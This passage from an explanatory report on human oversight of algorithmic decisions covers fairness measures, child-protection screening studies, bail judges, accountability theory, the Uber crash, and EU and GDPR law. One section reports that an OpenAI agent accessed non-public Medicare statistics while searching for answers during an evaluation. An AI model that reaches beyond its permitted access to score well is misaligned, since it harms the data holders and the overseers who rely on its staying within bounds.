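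The same freedom can also widen the gap. An officer may be prejudiced against group A, or more readily give the benefit of the doubt to people who remind her of herself. Even if every officer treats the two groups alike, the gap can widen if officers who deal mostly with group B reverse more refusals than those who deal mostly with group A.

### Equal decisions and equal errors

Whether a gap is unfair depends partly on what one measures. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires a decision to affect the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, so people in the same situation face the same chance of a mistake whatever their group. A looser standard, equality of opportunity, requires this only for people who qualify for the decision.

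These standards conflict when the groups differ in how many people qualify. Suppose a child protection agency receives 100 reports about children in group A and 100 about children in group B. In group A, 40 of the children are in danger, and in group B, 20 are. In both groups, the agency investigates 75% of the children in danger and 25% of those who are safe.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
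| Children in danger whom the agency investigates | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Safe children whom it investigates | 15 of 60 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All children whom it investigates | 45% | 35% |
| Investigations that find a child in danger | 67% | 43% |

The error rates are equal, but the agency investigates group A more often, and it finds danger less often when it investigates group B. Even an agency that made no mistakes would investigate 40% of group A and 20% of group B. If it had to investigate 30% of each, it would miss at least ten of the 40 endangered children in group A and visit at least ten safe families in group B.

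A gap in investigation rates can still be harmful. The agency has to infer danger from reports and past records, and if neighbours and teachers report group A more readily, those records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Researchers therefore try to separate warranted disparities, which reflect real differences in need, from unwarranted ones, which remain between children who face the same danger.

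### Child protection in Allegheny County

The most detailed evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports a concern about a child to the county, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse, so the score matters only for other reports, which mostly concern neglect.

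The tool's first version drew on county records, including those of child welfare, criminal justice and public health services. It predicted whether, within two years, the county would receive another report about a child if it didn't investigate, and whether it would place the child in foster care if it did. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and a supervisor had to approve any decision not to.

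*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child who scored 15 or more. It reported that the rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, compared with nine for the workers. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including in the children's identification numbers. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with corrected data.

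| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result survived the correction. The tool alone would have had more than twice the workers' gap.

However, the hypothetical rule also leads to more investigations, which could by itself widen the gap. Cheng and colleagues chose a cutoff of 15 partly because it gave an investigation rate close to the workers'. On the corrected data, the rule would have led to investigations of 59% of Black and white children, compared with 47% for the workers. A stricter rule, limited to children whose default was investigation, would have covered 26% of all children, with a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' rate falls between those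 of the two rules, but their gap is smaller than both, so the extra investigations probably don't explain the difference.

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors to find out why they disagreed with the tool. Many said that it gave too little weight to what the caller had just reported. In one case, the tool gave the top score of 20 to a family with a long history of using public services. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing.

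Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public agencies and too low if they didn't. For example, the county's records include public therapy but not therapy that a family pays for privately. Because Black families in the county had more contact with these agencies on average, workers who discounted such records would tend to lower the scores of Black families more. The county disputes part of this account. According to its documentation, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families.

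Five screeners said they also took into account racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they never considered race, and a supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the period in the data, and by then the county was using a newer version of the tool.

It is unclear whether the workers' smaller gap came with lower accuracy. The original analysis found the tool alone more accurate, at 51.0% compared with 46.5% for the workers. On the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either was better.

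The measure is also weak. It counts an investigation as correct if the county later removed the child from home or soon received another report. But only the county can remove a child, and it is more likely to do so if it investigates. Several workers added that they were judging whether the child was safe now, for example whether there was food in the fridge, rather than trying to predict either outcome. On the same measure, the difference in accuracy between Black and white children was 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 for the workers.

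### A fault in the scores

A software fault let researchers test whether Allegheny's workers could spot bad scores. For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the scores shown for 10,946 reports with the scores the tool should have shown.

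The tool influenced the workers. Among reports that should have been marked for investigation by default, the share they investigated rose from 65% before the launch to 77% after it. Among other reports, it fell from 61% to 49%. But workers didn't simply follow displayed scores that were too low. Their odds of investigating these reports were about 70% higher than for reports with the same true score displayed correctly, after adjusting for the type of allegation, the worker and the time of year.

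That figure suggests that workers noticed warning signs in the call or the records. It could also reflect differences between the reports, because the fault did not affect them at random. The zeros were more likely to matter for families with certain kinds of history, and those families may have looked more worrying for other reasons.

The default influenced workers more than the score did. When the fault hid a default that should have appeared, workers were less likely to investigate. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight automation bias.

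Workers did not override the tool more for one racial or income group than for another, once the researchers accounted for the scores and allegations. Yet the disparities in their decisions were much smaller than those of the tool alone. This fits what the screeners said in interviews. They could narrow the gap by considering facts that the score left out, without applying a different standard to each race.

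### Whether the tool helped the workers

The workers improved on the tool, but it is less certain that using it improved their decisions. On the corrected data, the gap barely changed after the launch, and Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change in racial or income disparities.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed after the scoring tool's launch. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, the county was about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. That gap then narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, the gap was about six points before the launch and narrowed by about three.

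The tool also reduced the gap in removals by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. The researchers counted a removal if the county took any child on the report into foster care within three months. They used abuse reports as a control group because the county investigated all of those regardless of the score.

The studies may not contradict each other. Fogliato and colleagues had less than a third as many reports, which would nearly double the margin of error, and they used a strict test of significance, so they could have missed a change of three points. The longer study's weakness is that it assumes the rates for Black and white families would have moved in parallel without the tool. The state broadened its legal definition of child abuse in the same period, which could have affected the two groups differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the rates had followed similar trends before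 the launch, which makes that explanation less likely. Two of those three researchers helped develop the tool.

A tool with a large disparity of its own can still reduce the disparity in workers' decisions by making them treat families with similar scores alike. Suppose workers investigate 80% of high-scoring Black families and 65% of high-scoring white families, and a default to investigate raises the rates to 85% and 80%. The gap among those families shrinks from 15 percentage points to five. In Allegheny, the reduction was concentrated among high-scoring reports, where the default applied, and workers also became more consistent with one another. If the county had followed the score alone, the gap between Black and white families with the same score would have disappeared, but the overall gap would have grown because Black families have high scores more often.

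Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that wrongful investigations and missed cases became less common for both Black and white children. They identified mistakes by whether children were later removed from their homes, so this finding also depends on the county's own decisions.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides stronger evidence on what a tool adds to workers' judgment. It reports a trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see an algorithm's score for a random half of households, but not for the others.

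Each team had about five social workers, who discussed each report until they all agreed. The algorithm predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years, mainly from the family's past contact with child protection. It didn't use the new allegation, which only the team had. It gave a score but no recommendation, so the team had to decide what the score meant for the case.

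Children whose teams had the tool went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase, so this result alone could be due to chance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, which was statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the tool, so the improvement came from choosing different families to investigate.

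Teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words that related the new report to earlier ones. Almost all of the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

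The evidence on disparities is weaker. The difference in harm between disadvantaged children and others fell by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar score. With the tool, the rates were about the same. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

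### Simulating the algorithm alone

No family in the Colorado trial had its case decided by the algorithm alone. The law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score, so the county couldn't have tested this. Grimon and Mills simulated it with the families whose teams had no score. They ranked the children by score and supposed that the county would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated. They then estimated each child's later harm as follows:

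| Team's actual decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm used in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | The harm that occurred, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred, minus an assumed benefit |

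Suppose a child's harm score was 1.2 standard deviations above average and the team hadn't investigated, but the algorithm would have selected the case for investigation. If an investigation reduces harm by 0.5 standard deviations, the child's simulated score is 0.7. The researchers tried a range of reductions and never let a child's score fall below the level for no hospital visits.

These assumptions favour the algorithm because they count the benefit to every child it would have added but not the harm to any child it would have dropped. Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the simulated algorithm when the assumed benefit was below one standard deviation, and about as well when it was larger. The difference was not statistically significant.

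Grimon and Mills conclude that people working with the algorithm would do better than automation. For children's health, their results support only the weaker claim that automation would probably not have done better. The simulation also assumes that an investigation helps every child by the same amount, although the teams may have been good at choosing the children it would help most.

The simulation is more reliable for disparities in investigations, because it needs only the scores to determine whom the algorithm would investigate. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the tool did. Estimated gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller for teams with the tool than for the algorithm alone, though some of these estimates are imprecise. For Black children, the gap was larger for teams without the tool, at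 20 points, than for the algorithm alone.

### Judges who widened the gap

Research on American courts shows that human discretion can also make a disparity worse. In a 2019 study, Albright examined judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to require bail. According to Cheng and colleagues, the racial gap in these decisions was larger than when judges decided without the algorithm, and larger than the gap in the algorithm's own recommendations.

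According to Fogliato and colleagues, Albright found two causes of the difference in treatment. Judges were more likely to overrule the algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as low or moderate risk than when it gave a white defendant the same rating. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the algorithm's recommendations more often.

Differences between counties can produce a racial gap in release rates even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Suppose the algorithm recommends release for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants. Judges in one county follow the recommendation 90% of the time, and judges in another follow it 60% of the time. If 700 of the white defendants but 300 of the Black defendants are in the first county, 81% of the white defendants are released, compared with 69% of the Black defendants. Checking each judge for bias would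 not reveal the cause.

Simulations had suggested that courts could jail far fewer people by using risk scores. Fogliato and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac among the researchers who found that these reductions rarely happened in practice, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the scores. A simulation of an algorithm that decides alone is therefore a poor forecast of what happens when judges use it. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research by Skeem and others in which uneven use of a risk score widened the gap between rich and poor defendants.

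### Following fair and unfair advice alike

The bail judges followed recommendations selectively. Reviewers can also fail to distinguish a discriminatory AI from a fair one. The European Commission tested this with human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair.

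A fair AI reduced gender bias in participants' decisions, but their own biases still had an effect. Both findings make sense if people sometimes follow the AI's advice and otherwise use their own judgment. Suppose an AI recommends hiring 60% of men and 40% of women, and recruiters follow it in 70% of cases. If they hire half of each group in the remaining cases, they will hire 57% of men and 43% of women overall. This reduces the gap from 20 points to 14, even if the recruiters don't notice that the AI discriminates.

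If the AI is fair and the recruiters are the ones who prefer men 60% to 40%, the result is 53% for men and 47% for women. The recruiters have introduced a six-point gap, so the company would discriminate less if it ran the AI without them.

In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EU Policy Lab recommends telling reviewers when to override an AI and giving them data on their own decisions. Its summary does not mention a test of either measure.

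### Telling people about an AI's bias

A warning might help reviewers who can't recognise a biased AI. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 members of the US public to decide whether to grant parole. The profiles came from real criminal records, which the researchers rearranged so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

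Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was towards one ethnic group. The researchers measured the difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. The average difference was 27 percentage points without the AI, 17 with its recommendation, and 11 with both the recommendation and the chart.

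The number of cases could explain the whole improvement in fairness that Daish and colleagues attribute to the charts. Participants judged eight cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. With eight cases, a participant's accuracy for each race is based on only four decisions, so even an unbiased person will often do much better on one race by luck. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time, about the average in this experiment, would show differences of roughly 27, 19 and 14 percentage points in the three conditions. The reported differences are no larger.

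The researchers say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of cases had no significant effect. This result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. A fairer comparison would give participants the same number of cases in each condition.

The recommendations and the charts weren't real either. To balance the design, the researchers made the AI recommend parole for half of the reoffenders and half of the others in every group, so the AI alone would have been right 50% of the time, with no racial gap. Participants were about 60% accurate with or without its recommendations. Daish and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently to a working AI. Their experiment doesn't show whether warning reviewers about bias helps them correct it.

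### When discretion narrows a gap

The studies differ in how large a disparity people produced on their own. Before Allegheny had its tool, the gap in workers' decisions was less than half of what the tool alone would have produced, so the workers had a lot to correct. In Colorado, teams had the larger problem with low-scoring Black children and the algorithm had the larger problem with Hispanic and low-income children, so each could offset a weakness of the other. The European professionals showed biases of their own even when they worked with a fair AI.

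The child protection workers also had information that the algorithms lacked, above all what the caller had just reported. Extra information can't be enough for people to overrule an algorithm well, because judges also have information about defendants that a risk score leaves out, yet most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did no better than chance when they overruled an algorithm.

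The way people shared the work may have mattered more. Allegheny's screeners sat in one office, discussed difficult reports and passed each one to a supervisor. Colorado's teams had to agree. Colleagues who see one another's decisions can question a double standard and are less likely to develop different habits. Albright's judges worked in separate counties, where such habits could develop. In Colorado, some disparities fell more when the teams were larger, although the county didn't assign team sizes at random. None of these studies isolated the effect of how people worked together, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

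An organisation can check whether its own reviewers widen or narrow the gap between groups if it records the AI's output before anyone changes it. It can then calculate the gap for those outputs and for the final decisions. Breaking the results down by office and by the direction of each override would reveal both of the patterns that Albright found. The comparison would not show how much of the gap is warranted. To work that out, the organisation would need to know what would have happened to the people it decided differently about.

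## Who answers for a decision

An organisation that compares what its AI recommended with what its staff decided can find out where a disparity arose. It still has to settle who must explain the disparity and bear the consequences. A common proposal is to involve a person in every decision, so that someone can always answer for it. The reasoning has four premises:

1. If a decision wrongly harms someone, a person or body must answer for it.
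2. An AI system cannot do so.
3. Answering for a decision requires knowledge of what was happening and control over it.
4. A person who makes or approves the decision has that knowledge and control.

The third premise is true of blame but not of every other kind of answering, and the fourth is often false.

### What answering requires

Corrêa and colleagues treat paying compensation and responding to penalties as abilities that only humans have so far. Companies and public bodies also do both, through the people who run them. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" with their own liability, but the Commission never proposed this. Insurance could compensate a robot's victim, but the prospect of a fine would not make the robot more careful.

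Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses the carpenter a loan. What she needs from the bank determines who can answer to her.

| What she may want | Who can provide it | Must they have controlled the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Anyone with access to adequate records | No |
| Compensation | The bank or its insurer | No |
| Someone to blame | A person or body that could have prevented the mistake | Yes |
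| A change that prevents a repeat | Whoever can alter the model or the procedure | Only over future decisions |

Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so someone can already owe compensation for a decision they didn't control. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies it to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers of defective software must compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data. The directive wouldn't help the carpenter, because her loss is purely financial.

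### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias observed that people traditionally blame the maker for a faulty machine and the operator for misusing one. He argued that blaming either would be unjust when the machine learns, because nobody wrote the rules it follows and neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

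One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing each result. The bank can't predict that its model will refuse this carpenter, but it can estimate how often the model refuses people who would have repaid. Managers who know that rate and use the model anyway can answer for their choice. Matthias's gap remains for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated or tested for. A reviewer closes that gap only if she can recognise a mistake that the developers could not foresee.

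Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects.

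Neither condition requires a person to review each case. A risk manager who tests a credit model, restricts it to small loans and can withdraw it might meet the tracing condition without reviewing any applications. Cigna's doctors signed their rejections of insurance claims but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, so they probably would not have met the condition.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count when people's interests conflict. A model could respond well to the bank's wish to avoid defaults but poorly to the carpenter's interest in a fair assessment. The account also does not specify how closely a system must track those reasons, so a bank could claim to have meaningful control on weak evidence, such as a manager having once approved a policy.

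### When the nearest person takes the blame

Giving a person formal authority without real control can weaken accountability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the legal scholar Johann Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes. People first blamed the pilots, but an automated system had kept pushing the aircraft's nose down, and Laux says the pilots "had no chance".

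The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a less clear-cut case. A test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but it waited a second before responding, a delay meant to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the car drove itself.

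The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the failure of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to monitor the road, and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

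In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez could have braked, so she bore some blame, unlike the Boeing pilots in Laux's view. But she controlled only the last few seconds, while Uber controlled the software, the emergency braking and the size of the crew. Uber paid compensation, but only Vasquez faced criminal punishment.

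Reviewers in other fields can have even less control. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not report that the AI had begun to fail. A hospital that held them responsible for the AI's mistakes would have blamed them for a malfunction they had not recognised.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, extended this concern to the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

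Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to adopt without fixing the flaws. When an algorithm causes harm, the policies let the agency that chose it and the vendor that built it shift responsibility to the official who had the final say.

A court can find a tool acceptable because a human makes the final decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, although the company that made the tool kept its method secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. These safeguards work only if judges can give the score the right weight.

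Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm before anyone has to supervise it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge many of the weaknesses of human oversight but say it still seems preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. Whether oversight is preferable depends on what would happen without it. Suppose caseworkers misjudge 10% of cases on their own, an algorithm misjudges 15%, and caseworkers reviewing the algorithm misjudge 13%. Review is better than the algorithm alone, but if the agency would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of review,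 that promise has raised the error rate from 10% to 13%.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. Allegheny County's child protection workers noticed some faulty scores and produced a smaller racial gap than their tool would have alone. But this evidence is compatible with his proposal, because the county could have presented it to justify its arrangements.

Laux offers a different remedy in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepts that human overseers are unreliable, but would keep them and design institutions on the assumption that they will fail. Democracies already treat officials this way, for instance by limiting their terms and letting courts examine their decisions. In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Banks agrees that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm or secure accountability. She argues that good oversight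 depends on professionals' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected, and warns that convincing AI output may discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice. Her approach might improve decisions, but involving more people can make it harder to establish who should answer for a bad one.

Under Green's approval process, a public body could still approve an algorithm as carelessly as a tired official approves its outputs, and voters may tolerate errors that affect an unpopular minority. His proposal also covers only government agencies, so it would not apply to the carpenter's bank.

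### Answering as an organisation

An institution that chooses to use an AI system may be able to answer for its decisions without assigning a person to each case. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, without needing to find an employee who had approved the answer.

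Insisting on a responsible individual can let an organisation escape liability. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed because English law required proof that a senior individual who embodied the company was guilty. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who discusses the disaster in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), argues that a company can itself be fit to be held responsible, even where no member is sufficiently at fault, because it forms judgments and acts on them through its own procedures.

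Organisational liability does not always deter harmful decisions. If removing human review saves a bank €5 million a year and the resulting mistakes cost it €1 million a year in compensation, the bank profits by continuing, and its managers may face no personal consequences.

British financial regulation reduces this problem by making named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise a supplier. He answered for decisions he controlled, such as how to check that the supplier was ready. A bank could similarly make one manager answerable for testing its credit model and monitoring its errors.

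### OpenAI in Australia

A recent case tested whether a company can answer for an AI agent whose individual actions nobody approved. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026), OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a publicly available address. OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers during an evaluation and accessed no personal health records.

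Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He described the breaches as accidental and admitted the company's response had not been good enough. He promised immediate notification, more monitoring during training, and a review of agents' testing back to November 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

Kwon's testimony included an explanation and a commitment to change, which are two parts of answerability, and he could give both without having supervised the agent. But the government could not ask for an explanation until it knew about the breach, and for months it depended on OpenAI to discover and disclose what had happened. An executive from Anthropic, a competitor, told the inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,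 create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged such notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify.

There has also been little sign of a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, but this is uncertain because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked about it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

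On 10 November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, a company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures to prevent it.

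Such an offence would address Matthias's problem because courts would judge a company's precautions rather than whether someone predicted the agent's action. Its effect would depend on what courts accept as reasonable steps. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, so these were still proposals in November 2026.

### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore doesn't require a human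 to review every significant decision in advance.

The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a decision shared by two organisations. SCHUFA, a credit agency, had scored an applicant whom a lender then refused, and it argued that the lender alone had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender might be unable to explain SCHUFA's score. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a bank employee signs the final decision.

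The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so both duties would apply to a system used to decide on the carpenter's loan.

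In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the bias also arises from how the deployer organises the work. Even a well-designed warning can fail if a bank gives its officers too little time. They add that a breach would be hard to prove, because showing that an officer relied too heavily on an output often requires knowing what the correct decision was.

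Providers and deployers face fines under the Act for breaching these duties, which gives them a reason to support their overseers. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not directly regulate liability, so a person harmed by a decision has to rely on other law to establish who must compensate them.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Laux attributes the delay to the lack of technical standards that companies could follow to comply.

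California adopted a law in September 2026 against dismissals decided by AI alone. How much such a rule protects workers depends on what a manager must do for the decision not to count as the AI's alone. If a signature were enough, an employer could comply by having a supervisor approve a list of names without looking at anyone's work. A stricter reading would require the supervisor to examine the evidence and have the authority to keep the worker on.

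## Reasons, appeals and corrections for the people affected

A law that bans decisions made by AI alone does little for people who never learn that an AI was involved. To challenge a decision, people need to know that an AI was involved, why the decision went against them, and how to reach someone who can change it, though only some of these needs require a human.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose the bank's model turns down the carpenter whose spring income fell because a customer paid late. The EDPS notes that people are not always aware of automated decisions about them. The bank can solve this by adding a standard sentence to its refusal letters saying that the decision was automated.

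The carpenter then needs a reason specific to her. The bank considers income, debts and payment history for every applicant, so telling her this would not explain her refusal. The bank's software can look for a specific reason by changing her data and recalculating until the refusal becomes an approval. It might find that the model would have approved her if she had earned €1,500 more between March and May. An explanation of this kind, which gives a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision, is called counterfactual. The software can test it directly on the model, whereas an officer without that calculation would have to guess why the model refused her.

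The explanation also helps her decide what to contest. If the model had counted a debt belonging to someone with the same name, she could send proof, and the software could recalculate her risk from the corrected record. The late payment is harder to deal with, because her income figure is accurate and the model has no input for an unpaid invoice. A human adds most in cases like this, where someone has to read the invoice, judge whether it makes the spring figures misleading, and approve the loan despite the score.

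That person needs the authority to change the result. An employee who can only rerun the model will give the carpenter the same answer. The EDPS describes a similar weakness at Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise students' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

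### The right to an explanation

The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as an adequate explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, how it had reached the result.

The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The company could not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Software can produce that kind of explanation without human help.

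Companies often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. Human judgment is important here because software can't settle how much secrecy is justified.

The ruling concerns decisions covered by the GDPR's rules on solely automated processing. A bank that adds genuine human review could therefore weaken an applicant's claim to an explanation of the score. For many high-risk uses, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a person makes the decision based on the AI's output.

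### Are human reasons any better?

An officer can explain her decision in ordinary language and answer questions about it, but her explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

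Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. These explanations were about as specific and confident as those for their real choices.

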